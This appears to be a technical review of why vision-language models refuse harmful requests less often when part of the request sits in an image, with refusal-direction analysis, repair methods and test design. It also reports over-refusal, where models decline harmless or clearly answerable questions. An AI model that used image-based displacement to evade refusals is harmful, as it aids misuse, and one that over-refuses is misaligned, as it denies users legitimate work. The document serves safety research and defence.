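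Several controls had almost no effect at the same strength:

- **A random direction** changed at most one case in 24.
- **The direction that the logit lens uses for "cat"** also changed at most one.
- **The average difference between image tokens of cats and dogs** did no better.
- **The "cat" direction added to the words of the question** instead of the image changed none.

The experiment shows that GLM-5.2's answer depends on the image tokens in a way the Jacobian lens can predict. It is weaker evidence that the adapter represents cats along this direction, because the lens defines the direction by how strongly it raises the final score of "cat". Adding it should therefore favour "cat" even if no real picture produces such a vector. The average difference between cats and dogs came from real pictures, and its failure adds to this doubt. Lee and colleagues call the steering results supporting,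 not conclusive, evidence for the lens.

The same method failed on the Qwen3 systems with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. At any strength, it changed at most one case in 12, although the systems answered correctly before the intervention. The Jacobian lens also distinguished dogs from cats poorly in these systems, and the logit lens worked better in their later layers.

The evidence that the adapter delivers ready-made concepts therefore comes from a single language model. As with the benchmark scores, the comparison with Qwen3 can't show whether size caused the difference. The LatentLens results don't show a simple effect of size either. In those results, 78% of tokens were interpretable for a system with 72 billion weights, but only 33% to 35% were for two systems with 32 and 34 billion.

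### Do large models converge on similar representations?

An adapter would have an easier task if image encoders and language models already represented the world in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that their representations are becoming more alike. The researchers think pictures and text both record the same world, so models that learn either one well enough will converge on a shared statistical model of it.

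They don't compare vectors from two models directly. Instead, they take a collection of captioned images and compare which items each model places close together. For each item, they find the k most similar images according to the vision model and the k most similar captions according to the language model:

alignment = average of (number of items in both lists / k)

Huh and colleagues scored how closely vision models and language models agree on which items are similar. The score is high if, for example, a vision model places a photograph of a lake near photographs of rivers, and a language model places the lake caption near the river captions. The researchers found that better models of either kind agreed more with models of the other kind. They also cite LiMBeR, which connected the two kinds of model with a single linear map.

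A result from Lee and colleagues seems to contradict this. Their linear map from Kimi's word embeddings to Qwen3's fitted badly, even though two language models with many tokens in common should be easier to map between than a language model and an image encoder.

The poor fit rules out a strong version of the hypothesis, in which models differ only by a linear change of coordinates at every stage. But it doesn't contradict what Huh and colleagues measured. If a straight line of points is bent into a gentle arc, every point keeps its nearest neighbours, but no linear map can turn the line into the arc. The fit was also between embeddings, which represent tokens before the model has processed any context. Two models could have very different embeddings and still agree more in their middle layers, where image tokens seem to have their closest matches.

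*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) poses a more serious challenge to the hypothesis. It compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights using CKA, a common measure of similarity. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864, while trained models scored 0.612. Much of the similarity between language models may therefore come from their shared transformer design rather than from learning about the same world. The paper presents this as a limit on the hypothesis, not a refutation. The result also fits Shukor and Cord's view that architecture is a main reason frozen models can process images.

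*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that this kind of similarity can't establish what a representation is about. If dogs and grass often appear together, for example, two models could place the same pictures close together even though one responds to the dogs and the other to the grass. The paper adds that *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds.

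An adapter can work without full convergence. It is trained with gradients from one particular language model, so it can find whatever vectors that model responds to, as prefix tuning does. But a small adapter has little capacity to recognize what a picture shows. It needs an encoder whose features already separate the things users will ask about, and a language model that has already learned about those things from text.

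## Why refusals learned on text can fail on images

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime, by showing them examples of harmful requests paired with refusals late in training. If the model handles only text, all of these examples are text. Developers who add vision later rarely add many examples with images, because harmful image data are much harder to collect. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), models with vision typically inherit their refusals from the language model and get little safety training on images.

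A frozen language model keeps the refusals it learned from text. But an adapter adds no new examples of what to refuse, and some harmful requests make sense only with an image. Nobody could ask the text-only GLM-5.2 to identify a stranger in a photograph, so its developers had little reason to train it to refuse such requests. Baseten's adapter then let it name some people in photographs.

Other requests can arrive as text alone or as text with an image. When there is an image, its tokens affect the hidden states of the words after them. These tokens don't resemble any word embedding, so they can produce hidden states that didn't occur in refusal training. The model may still refuse, since neural networks often handle new inputs sensibly, but its training didn't test whether it would.

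Ordinary adapter training could also make refusals less likely. It raises the probability of the responses in the training data, which usually describe the picture or answer the question. If none of them are refusals, any probability the model gives to refusing leaves less for the correct response. Training therefore favors image tokens that make the model answer regardless of the content. Lee and colleagues saw a similar side effect when their adapters learned to suppress reasoning because the training responses contained none. They didn't test whether the adapters also suppressed refusals.

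### An example with invented numbers

Researchers have found a refusal direction in the hidden states of many chat models. Harmful requests that the model refuses lie further along this direction than harmless ones. The model refuses requests that lie beyond a certain distance along it, called the refusal boundary.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the hidden state of a typical harmless request is at 0, and the model refuses anything beyond a boundary at 3. A harmful request in text is at 5, so the model refuses it. When the same request comes with an image, its hidden state moves to 2 and the model answers, even though the model's weights and the boundary haven't changed. Researchers call this displacement of the hidden states a representation shift.

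If this account is right, a model should refuse the same request less often when part of it is in an image. The model's hidden states for harmful requests with images should usually fall short of the boundary, and pushing them past it should still make the model refuse.

### Refusal rates for matched requests

*MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested these predictions on 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, which provides each request both as text alone and as text with an image. The image can contain part of the request. For example, the text may ask for the steps of an activity that is named only by a phrase in the image.

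The tests covered four open models and two closed ones, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused. The last column gives the drop as a share of the text-only rate.

| Model | Text only | With image | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.56 | 0.62 | 40.94 | 99% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.35 | 4.01 | 26.34 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.00 | 49.79 | 32.21 | 39% |
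| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.23 | 49.28 | 26.95 | 35% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02 | 57.00 | 26.02 | 31% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.03 | 46.91 | 22.12 | 32% |

LLaVA refused 404 of the 972 requests as text but only six with images. The other models lost fewer of their refusals, but with so many requests, none of these drops is likely to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues note that deliberately optimised images can also weaken refusals.

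The exact refusal rates are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues later retested the same open models on 772 of the 972 image requests, again with no defence added. LLaVA refused 25.39%, or about 196 requests, compared with only six of the full 972 in the earlier experiment. LLaVA-NeXT refused 29.15%, Qwen2.5-VL 36.53% and Llama 3.2 Vision 61.25%.

The paper doesn't explain the difference. The definition of a refusal may have changed, since the published instructions for the judge, GPT-4o mini, also count a response that only describes the image as a refusal. In the later figures, all four models still refuse fewer requests with images than as text, but LLaVA-NeXT's drop almost disappears and Llama 3.2 Vision's shrinks from 27 points to 15.

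*Text2VLM* (2025) also found that LLaVA and VILA models refused harmful requests less often when part of the text was in an image, especially medical requests. On the other datasets, the models often failed to refuse even when the whole request was text, so their refusal rates had less room to fall.

### Estimating the refusal direction and boundary

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that adding a refusal direction to the hidden states of text models made them refuse, and removing it stopped them from refusing, as *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) recounts.

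Zhang and colleagues estimated the direction from text alone:

1. Run harmless text requests through the model, along with harmful ones that it refuses. At each layer, record the hidden state of the request's last token.
2. Choose the layer where the two groups are least alike, as measured by the average cosine similarity of randomly matched pairs. This was layer 23 of 32 in LLaVA and layer 30 of 40 in Llama 3.2 Vision.
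3. Subtract the average hidden state of the harmless requests from that of the refused ones, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction d.

They used text because LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT refused too few image requests to give a stable estimate. To find the boundary, they then took 20 harmless requests and pushed each hidden state e along d:

e′ = e + m · d

For each request, a binary search found the smallest m that turned the answer into a refusal. The median of the 20 values is the boundary, τ. A request x counts as inside the boundary if

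(e(x) − μ) · d > τ

where μ is the average hidden state of harmless requests of the same kind, either text or text with images.

Zhang and colleagues say the boundary learned from text is still valid for images, but their method estimates a separate τ for requests with images. This supports only the narrower claim that the direction still applies to images, while the distance to the boundary can change.

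### Pushing the hidden states in other directions

A large enough push in any direction might disrupt a model and make it decline to answer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues took 50 harmless image requests for each model and applied pushes of equal size in different directions. The table gives the percentage of requests that the models then refused.

| Direction of the push | LLaVA | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL | Llama 3.2 Vision |
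|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the refusal direction | 78 | 68 | 92 | 82 |
| Opposite to it | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| At right angles to it | 4 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The later layers of all four models therefore still turn this direction into a refusal when an image is present. Since the size of the push, τ, is a median, we would expect it to flip about half of the requests. It flipped more, which suggests that τ is a rough estimate and somewhat too high.

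The experiment doesn't show that image requests use all the same safety mechanisms as text requests. *Compositional Unalignment* cites studies that found several separate safety directions in a single model, and other studies that found text and images shared safety-related neurons unevenly.

### Where harmful requests with images end up

The next table gives the percentage of the 972 harmful requests that were inside the boundary.

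| Model | Text only | With image | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 31.89 | 0.00 | 31.89 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 31.79 | 0.01 | 31.78 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 91.56 | 42.59 | 48.97 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 88.99 | 51.85 | 37.14 |

(The 0.01 must be a slip, because a single request would be 0.10%.)

In all eight cases, the share of requests inside the boundary is within 13 percentage points of the refusal rate in the first table. This is good evidence for the account, because the boundary comes from pushing harmless requests and not from counting how many harmful ones the model refused. The evidence would be stronger if Zhang and colleagues had shown that the individual requests inside the boundary were the ones the models refused.

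Harmful requests with images could fall short of the boundary for two reasons. On the invented scale, the boundary is at 3, and text requests are at 0 if harmless and 5 if harmful. Images might move every request back by 3, putting harmless ones at −3 and harmful ones at 2. Or they might leave harmless requests at 0 and move only harmful ones to 2, so the model distinguishes them less clearly. Adding the same correction to every request would undo the first change, but it wouldn't restore the lost separation in the second.

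The evidence points more towards the second. Zhang and colleagues report that harmful image requests lie much closer to harmless ones than harmful text requests do. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) places requests to locate something in an image on a scale where the average harmless text request is at 0 and the average harmful one is at 1. In VisionReasoner-7B, the harmful image requests averaged 0.08 and the harmless ones 0.04. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the averages were 0.23 and 0.15. However, the image requests also involve a different task from the text ones.

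### Similar averages can hide a different refusal coordinate

Harmful images may not reach the refusal boundary as easily as harmful text, even when image and text tokens are similar on average. In GLM-5.2, the average image token and the average text token point in nearly the same direction by the last layer, with a cosine similarity of 0.91.

But cosine similarity covers the whole vector, while refusal may depend on a small part of it. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the second was the position along the refusal direction. If the average harmful text request were at (100, 5) and the average harmful image request at (100, 2), their cosine similarity would be over 0.999. If the model refused only requests above 3 on the second number, it would refuse the text request and answer the image request. A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, so a difference along one direction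 can easily have little effect on the similarity. Even at a similarity of 0.91, two vectors of equal length are 0.42 of that length apart.

The two studies also measured different positions in the sequence. Lee and colleagues compared image tokens with text tokens, while Zhang and colleagues measured the last token of the request, where the model is about to start its answer, with and without an image. An image can move that last token along the refusal direction through attention, no matter how closely the image tokens resemble text tokens.

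### Whether the image version is less explicit

Models might refuse fewer image requests because the harmful intent is harder to recognise. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash to check whether the two versions of each request had the same intent. The models rated 97% and 98% of the harmful pairs as equivalent, respectively.

The judges' instructions for this check mention only the text part of the image version. That text doesn't name the activity, which appears only in the picture, so a judge without the picture couldn't make the comparison. Unless the judges also received the pictures, the result means little.

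A second check, of the answers that weren't refusals, found that the models usually identified the request. GPT-5.4-mini judged that 71% of LLaVA's answers fully addressed the original request, compared with 25% for LLaVA-NeXT, 70% for Qwen2.5-VL and 80% for Llama 3.2 Vision. Most of the remaining answers partly addressed it, and at most 16% were off topic. Each model had answered at least 488 requests, but the percentages are consistent with samples of 118, 16, 86 and 84 answers, in that order, so the LLaVA-NeXT figure is especially rough.

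A model can encode a request's meaning without encoding that it is harmful, or encode the harm without refusing. *Compositional Unalignment* cites research in which models encoded harmfulness and refusal separately. Zhang and colleagues' direction can't distinguish between these failures, because they derived it by comparing requests that are both harmful and refused with requests that are neither.

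*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) addresses the objection by starting with real toxic images and having LLaVA-NeXT write captions for them, which gave 20,531 pairs. A caption is unlikely to be more explicit than the picture it describes. Yet the vision-language models had very little defence against the images, although they handled the toxic captions about as safely as their original language models did.

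In MM-SafetyBench, adding an image can also mean removing harmful words from the text. A tester can separate the two changes by keeping the text the same and adding a blank image. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a blank image made models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. But in a pilot study for *Reimagining Safety Alignment with An Image* (2025), a blank image made a model refuse harmful requests more often.

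Other work suggests that an image can make refusals more or less likely. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* warns that features common to all images can align with the refusal direction, which would make the model more likely to refuse even harmless requests. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found that refusals depend on how the software attaches the image and on properties of the image unrelated to the request. The large drops on MM-SafetyBench may therefore come more from moving harmful content out of the text and into the image than from simply adding an image.

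### Whether tuning the language model weakens refusals

Many vision systems also train the language model, which can weaken its refusals directly. Zong and colleagues argued in 2024 that vision training makes language models forget some of their safety training, partly because the training data contains harmful examples.

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, tested an extreme case by fine-tuning Gemma3-4B, a small Google model that handles images. They used low-rank updates and 1,500 examples of faces paired with racially stereotyped answers. Another model scored the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated questions from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean more harmful behaviour. In their main setup, the score was 41.19 on text questions and 70.71 on questions with images.

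With the smallest updates, the text score stayed near its original level, at 1.19, while the image score was 39.12. (Exactly the same image score and margin of error appear for a different experiment, so one of these may be a copying mistake.) A text-only test could therefore miss most of the damage. But the harmful examples contained images, which may explain why the behaviour appeared more often with images. The scores also measure harmful answers in general, not refusals.

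Harmless data can weaken refusals too. Zhang and colleagues used an existing method to train four models to refuse every harmful image request in their test. They then tuned those models for five passes on 1,000 ordinary conversations about images, and the average refusal rate fell from 100% to 40.25%.

Tuning probably doesn't explain all of LLaVA's failure with images. LLaVA's developers trained its language model on image data, but it still refused most harmful requests in two text-only tests (86% in AdvBench and 95% in HEx-PHI), so its text refusals had largely survived. However, Gulati and Raval's results show that tuning can change how a model responds to images while leaving its text behaviour almost the same, so good text scores can't rule out some damage from tuning.

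Freezing the language model keeps it from forgetting the refusals it learned on text, because its weights don't change. But the adapter could still weaken those refusals. If training on ordinary image conversations can make a model answer more readily, it might also make an adapter produce image tokens that have the same effect.

### Evidence from frozen language models

Of the four open models in the refusal tests, only Llama 3.2 Vision has a frozen language model. The developers of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL trained their language models on images. OpenAI and Google don't disclose enough to tell whether GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash use frozen language models, and their services may use separate safety filters.

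Llama 3.2 Vision is therefore the best available test of how an adapter affects refusals. Its refusal rate fell by 27 points in the first measurement and about 15 in the second. Meta left the language model's weights unchanged, so forgetting in those weights can't have caused the drop. Meta reported adding safety data in a later stage of training, so the adapter may have learned some refusals. An adapter trained only on ordinary questions might reduce the refusal rate even more.

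Even this case doesn't match GLM-5.2 exactly, because Llama 3.2 Vision feeds the image in through new attention layers, while the GLM-5.2 adapter puts image tokens in the input sequence. Zhang and colleagues didn't test any system that combines a projector with a frozen language model.

The closed models had drops about as large as Llama 3.2 Vision's, so freezing probably isn't what makes image requests harder to refuse. A more likely common cause is that the models were trained on far fewer harmful requests with images than in text, though the closed models' training data aren't public.

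Neither Lee and colleagues nor Baseten has published a refusal test for the GLM-5.2 adapter. According to Baseten's model card, the language model's weights are byte-identical to the original, which is good evidence that it still refuses text requests as it did before. Matching weights don't show how often GLM-5.2 refuses a harmful request that comes with an image.

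## Restoring refusals and testing the repair

A builder can try to restore refusals at four points: before the request reaches the language model, in the adapter, in the hidden states as the model runs, or in the language model's weights. The first three leave the weights unchanged, so the builder can limit the repair to requests that contain an image and keep the answers to text-only requests the same.

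### Describing the image in words

If a model refuses harmful requests in text, the most direct repair is to turn the image into text. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, propose a method called ECSO, which has four steps:

1. The model answers the request with the image, as usual.
2. A second prompt asks the model whether its own answer is harmful. If the reply is no, the user gets the answer.
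3. If the reply is yes, the model writes a description of the image that covers what the user asked about.
4. The model answers again with the description in place of the image, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

ECSO changes no weights. It doesn't act entirely before the model runs, because the model first answers once with the image. A builder could skip the check and always replace the image with a description, but every harmless request would lose visual detail. Even a long description can leave out what matters. In one of Gou and colleagues' examples, the question depended on the positions of two elephants, and only a description written to address the question mentioned those positions.

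The check in step 2 is fairly reliable. Gou and colleagues collected 1,000 answers from LLaVA-1.5, half of them harmful, and the same model classified over 95% of them correctly. A model can therefore detect a harmful answer even when it didn't refuse the request.

On MM-SafetyBench requests that put the name of an activity in the picture, ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5's share of harmless answers from 48.8% to 86.4%. (The paper lists the starting average as 32.1%, but its eight category scores and its stated gain of 37.6 points both imply 48.8%.) For text versions of the requests, the share was 81.9%. ECSO probably did better because it adds an instruction to be harmless.

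ECSO can only be as good as the model's text refusals. Gou and colleagues left out five of the benchmark's 13 categories because text-only models already did badly on them. ECSO is also slow. Zhang and colleagues found that it added about seven seconds per request. On ordinary benchmarks, the check wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.6% of harmless requests. These mistakes do fairly little harm, since the model still answers from the description.

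### Training the adapter to refuse

A builder can also add refusals to the adapter's training data. The language model stays frozen, and the adapter learns to produce image tokens that lead the model to refuse.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on the four open models from their refusal tests. They trained only the adapter, using 200 harmful requests with images, each paired with a standard refusal. A second loss kept the output probabilities for harmless requests close to their original values. The average refusal rate on new harmful requests rose from 38.1% to 70.8%, but the score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, fell by about 10%.

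LLaVA's refusal rate rose from 25% to 60%, but the share of its answers that a separate safety classifier judged harmless stayed at 61%. So the adapter may mostly have learned to refuse requests that LLaVA had been answering harmlessly.

Refusals trained into an adapter may also be easy to undo. Lee and colleagues warn that a stronger prompt can override behaviour learned this way, though they didn't test refusals.

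Zhang and colleagues' results on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, are less discouraging. Adapter training raised the average refusal rate on these prompts from 43% to 72%. But more than a quarter still weren't refused, and the prompts weren't designed to defeat a trained adapter.

### Correcting the hidden states at run time

If an image displaces the hidden states, software can try to move them back while the model runs. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, do this with a method called CMRM. It estimates the effect of having any image at all, by comparing the question alone with the question plus a meaningless image:

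h′ = h(image) + α · [h(text) − h(blank)]

Here h(image) is the hidden state of the last token for the real request, h(text) is the one for the question alone, and h(blank) is the one for the question with a meaningless image. The strength α is between 0 and 1. The software can compute the difference separately for each request, which takes extra runs of the model, or use one typical direction for all of them. (A later equation in the paper subtracts the bracket, which would increase the shift, so that sign is presumably a slip.)

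The main test was VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful questions paired with harmless pictures. LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion weights gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the questions as text alone, 61.5% with the original picture and 56.9% with a blank one. Most of the increase in this test therefore came from adding an image, whatever it showed. CMRM lowered the rate with the original pictures to 3.2% when it computed the difference for each request, and to 5.4% when it used a single direction. Scores on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, fell by about two points.

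These results cover only requests that state the harm in words. If α is 1 and the image is blank, the formula returns the text-only hidden state, so the correction should restore the text refusal. The correction may not produce a refusal when the harm is in the picture, because the text alone may be a harmless question such as how to do "this activity".

CMRM also removes parts of the shift that have nothing to do with safety. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, try to avoid this with ShiftDC. They estimate the shift m by comparing requests that contain an image with versions in which a caption replaces it. They also find the direction from harmful to harmless text requests. If d is that direction, scaled to length 1, the safety-related part of the shift is (m · d)d, and removing only that part gives

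h′ = h − (m · d)d

Everything at right angles to d stays, ideally including the description of the picture. Zou and colleagues report that this improved safety in five systems without harming visual reasoning.

In their analysis, a simple classifier could use the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5 or MiniGPT-4 to separate harmful from harmless text requests with about 90% accuracy. For requests with images, accuracy was only about 65%, even when the classifier was trained on such requests. If this is because the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests have become mixed together, moving them all by the same amount will make the model refuse some of both.

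### Tuning the weights on refusals

The usual way to change the weights is to tune the model on examples of refusals. VLGuard, which Zong and colleagues published in 2024, provides about 2,000 training examples. In Liu and colleagues' tests, versions of LLaVA-1.5 tuned on VLGuard gave unsafe answers to between 0.2% and 2.0% of VLSafe prompts, and their ScienceQA scores almost didn't change.

This training teaches the model what to write. Zhang and colleagues instead train the hidden states directly, with a method called MMAligner. It uses the refusal direction d and the refusal boundary τ that they estimated for requests with images. For a request x, the distance past the boundary is

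δ(x) = (e(x) − μ) · d − τ

where e(x) is the request's hidden state and μ is the average for harmless requests with images. Two penalties push harmful requests past it, but not too far:

- **Lower bound:** the average of log(1 + exp(−δ)). At δ = −5, this is about 5, and at δ = 5 it is nearly zero.
- **Upper bound:** the average of max(0, δ)². This is zero until the request crosses the boundary and then grows quickly.

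The total is 0.5 times the first penalty plus 0.05 times the second. The penalty for the lower bound falls gradually and is still 0.69 at the boundary, although Zhang and colleagues call the bound hard. With these weights, the total is smallest when δ is about 1.2, so training pulls harmful requests to a point slightly beyond the boundary.

A second loss protects harmless requests with images. It penalises the squared distance between each request's old and new hidden state, along with any change in the mean and variance of each batch. Training alternates between the two losses. Because both apply to a single layer, they send no gradients to the later layers, which turn the refusal direction into a refusal.

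MMAligner changes the language model's weights through low-rank updates, which a server could leave out for text requests. Zhang and colleagues tested text requests with the updates in place, and refusal rates rose slightly in most cases. The only drop was for LLaVA on HEx-PHI, from 94.8% to 91.9%.

### How well MMAligner works

Zhang and colleagues trained on 200 pairs of requests from MM-SafetyBench and tested on 772 others. The table compares MMAligner with their own versions of the other repairs. It gives the percentage of harmful image requests that each model refused.

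| Repair | Language model's weights | LLaVA | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL | Llama 3.2 Vision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.4 | 29.2 | 36.5 | 61.3 | 38.1 |
| ECSO | Untouched | 15.7 | 21.1 | 51.2 | 55.1 | 35.8 |
| CMRM | Untouched | 37.6 | 74.5 | 73.1 | 63.5 | 62.1 |
| ShiftDC | Untouched | 39.3 | 73.7 | 74.2 | 64.8 | 63.0 |
| Adapter training | Untouched | 60.0 | 72.0 | 82.0 | 69.0 | 70.8 |
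| Refusal tuning, same 200 pairs | Changed | 36.7 | 84.2 | 82.0 | 66.2 | 67.3 |
| MMAligner | Changed | 100.0 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

MMAligner achieved its average of over 99% with little loss of usefulness. Scores fell by about 1.1% on MMBench and 1.6% on MMStar, another general test of image understanding. Both bounds seem to matter. Without the lower one, LLaVA refused only 19.7% of harmful requests. Without the upper one, all four models refused everything, but their average MMBench score fell from 70.7 to 68.4.

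The exact settings are less certain. Halving the weight of the upper bound lowered the MMBench average to 63.8, which is worse than the average with the bound removed. That makes little sense unless results vary a lot between runs.

The comparison is probably unfair to the other methods. Although Gou and colleagues had found that the image description in ECSO should depend on the question, Zhang and colleagues asked for a general one. Their version of CMRM shifted every token at one layer with a strength of 2, whereas the original corrects only the last token, at every layer, with a strength of at most 1. Their version of ShiftDC moved hidden states along the main direction of the whole shift, without isolating the safety-related part. These changes may explain why CMRM and ShiftDC lowered MMBench scores by at least 21% here but did little harm in their developers' tests.

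MMAligner did less well on requests unlike its training data. On SaLAD, a benchmark of everyday situations, the average refusal rate rose from 24% to 75%. The individual models' rates are all multiples of 5%, so each may come from as few as 20 requests. After further tuning on 1,000 ordinary conversations about images, the models still refused an average of 83% of the MM-SafetyBench requests. Models given ordinary refusal tuning fell to 44%.

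The results also look better because the definition of refusal includes responses that only describe the image. In two examples that Zhang and colleagues print, LLaVA-NeXT responded to harmful requests after the repair by describing the picture. These responses are safe, but the model may have failed to follow the requests rather than refused them.

Zhang and colleagues note that MMAligner needs access to the model's weights, was tested only on images with text, and relies on refusals that the model has already learned. It therefore can't add new refusals. For example, a builder would have to teach GLM-5.2 separately to refuse requests to identify strangers in photographs.

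Nobody has reported trying MMAligner's losses on an adapter alone. The losses require only gradients from the chosen layer, so a builder could use them to train a projector while the language model stays frozen. This would keep the model's behavior on text-only input unchanged, but a small projector might not be able to shift the representations of harmful requests without also shifting those of harmless ones.

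### Over-refusal

A model can score 100% on any test of harmful requests by refusing everything. The usual capability tests can also fail to detect over-refusal, because few of their questions look dangerous. For example, VLGuard tuning barely changed LLaVA's ScienceQA score. But *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* cites a 2026 result in which VLGuard tuning raised another model's refusal rate from 21% to 95% on MOSSBench, a collection of harmless requests that overcautious models tend to refuse.

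The paper's own, gentler repair tuned the language models of Qwen3-VL-8B and VisionReasoner-7B on a mixture of refusals, harmless requests and ordinary tasks. The original models wrote the answers to the harmless requests, so the training reinforced what they already did well. After tuning, the models refused at most 5.3% of harmless requests similar to the training data. On MOSSBench, though, Qwen3-VL's refusal rate rose from 15.3% to 24.7% with one form of refusal and 27.0% with another. Testing only with harmless requests from the same source as the training data would have missed most of this increase.

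Refusal rates also depend on the form of the answer requested. Qwen3-VL refused 78.0% of harmful requests from the VLSU benchmark when they called for an answer in words, but only 9.7% when they called for a box around something in the picture. Training on refusals in words lowered the refusal rate for box requests to 1.8%. Training on refusals to draw boxes raised that rate to over 90% and also improved refusals in words. However, when the training left out all safety examples in words, MOSSBench refusals rose to 55.0%.

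Adding a safety instruction to the prompt takes less compute than training, but it can also make the model refuse harmless questions, as training can. One such instruction, which allowed the model to return a dummy box instead of a real one, raised Qwen3-VL's refusals of harmless VLSU questions from 0% to 43.7%.

Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, found a similar effect with ordinary questions about pictures. They gave three models 2,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, first normally and then with an instruction not to answer if the answer was uncertain or not clearly visible. On VQAv2, the share of questions that Qwen3-VL declined rose from 0% to 32%, and Phi-3-Vision's rose from 7% to 44%. (The paper prints these as 0.32% and 0.44%, but they must be fractions, because some of its other values would amount to less than one question.)

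The instruction concerned uncertainty, not harm, and declining is sometimes the right response to uncertainty. But the models had answered most of these questions under the normal prompt, and Gupta and Chakraborty report that many of the declined ones were about clearly visible things. When the models declined, corrupting the image still changed the scores of their first words, so the image was affecting their output. A lower benchmark score after a safety repair may therefore mean that the system declines more often, not that it has become worse at recognizing what is in the image.

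### Harm that appears only in combination

A user might send a photograph of two cleaning products and ask, "Can I mix these?" Neither the picture nor the question is harmful, but answering yes could be dangerous if the products react to form a toxic gas. SIUO, short for "Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output", is a 2024 benchmark of cases like this.

CMRM is poorly suited to such a request because it moves the hidden state towards that of the question without the image, and the question alone is harmless. ECSO has a better chance, since a good description would put the products' names next to the question in text. But its first check would have to flag the original answer as dangerous, and the language model would have to have learned that the products react. MMAligner trains on requests whose harmful purpose appears openly in the image, so it may not learn to detect this kind of danger. None of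 the three papers reports results on SIUO.

The right response here is a warning rather than a refusal. A test that counts only refusals would mark a good warning as a failure, so the judge has to assess whether the answer is safe.

VLSU is meant to include combined harm, and *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* uses 659 VLSU items in which the picture is harmless but the whole request isn't. When asked to answer in words, the five models in the study refused an average of 62.9% of these items. But the text alone can still reveal the danger, as it does in the paper's example item, a question about where in a room someone could inject drugs without staff noticing.

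VLSBench, another benchmark from 2024, addresses this problem by using questions that don't reveal the risk in the image. By contrast, LLaVA-1.5 gave safe answers to about 98% of VLSafe's questions from the text alone, so it would still score about 98% if a repair made it ignore every image. A tester can catch this by first sending each question without its image. If the model already refuses, that question does little to test whether it can recognise danger in a picture.

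### Testing a repair before release

A useful refusal test changes one thing at a time. Each harmful request needs a version entirely in text and a version with part of it in an image. The tester also needs harmless requests in the same two forms, with similar wording and subjects. These comparisons then separate the possible causes of a change:

| Comparison | What a difference indicates |
|---|---|
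| Full text request, with and without a blank image | The effect of having any image |
| Full text request, with a blank image and with a relevant one | The effect of the picture's content |
| Full text request and its matched image version | The effect of moving part of the request into the image |
| Harmless requests with images, before and after the repair | Over-refusal |
| Text requests, before and after the repair | Damage to the original text behaviour |

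The blank image should be the same size as the real one, so that the number of image tokens doesn't also change. The text-only comparison should give identical output probabilities if the repair leaves the language model untouched. If the repair changes the language model's weights, the tester has to compare refusals and text skills separately.

None of the test requests should come from the data used for the repair, and at least one set should come from a different benchmark. The tester should also repeat the test after any later tuning and for every output format the product allows, such as boxes or commands to other software.

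The number of requests determines how small a change the test can detect. For Llama 3.2 Vision, Zhang and colleagues found a drop from 76.23% to 49.28% on 972 matched pairs, or about 27 points. Treating the text and image results as independent samples, the standard error of the drop is

√[(0.7623 × 0.2377 + 0.4928 × 0.5072) / 972] ≈ 0.021

or about 2 points. A 95% interval runs from roughly 23 to 31 points, so chance can't explain the drop.

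The samples aren't independent, because each request appears in both. Counting how many requests changed in each direction gives a more accurate standard error, which is usually smaller. For example, if the model refused 262 requests as text but not with an image, and none the other way around, the standard error would be 1.4 points.

Over-refusal tests need many requests too, because the rates are low. Zhang and colleagues found that MMAligner raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 1.67% for LLaVA-NeXT and from 1.67% to 3.33% for Llama 3.2 Vision. The other two models refused none. These figures fit a test of 60 requests, so each increase is one extra refusal. Even a model with no refusals in 60 requests could have a true rate of nearly 5%. With 1,000 requests and a true rate of 3%, the standard error would be about half a percentage point.

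A larger sample can't correct for an unclear definition of refusal. Zhang and colleagues' two refusal rates for the undefended Llama 3.2 Vision differ by far more than sampling error would explain. The tester should finalize the judge's instructions before the first run, use the same instructions after the repair, and check a sample of the verdicts by hand. The instructions should define separate categories for refusals, warnings, image descriptions and harmful answers.
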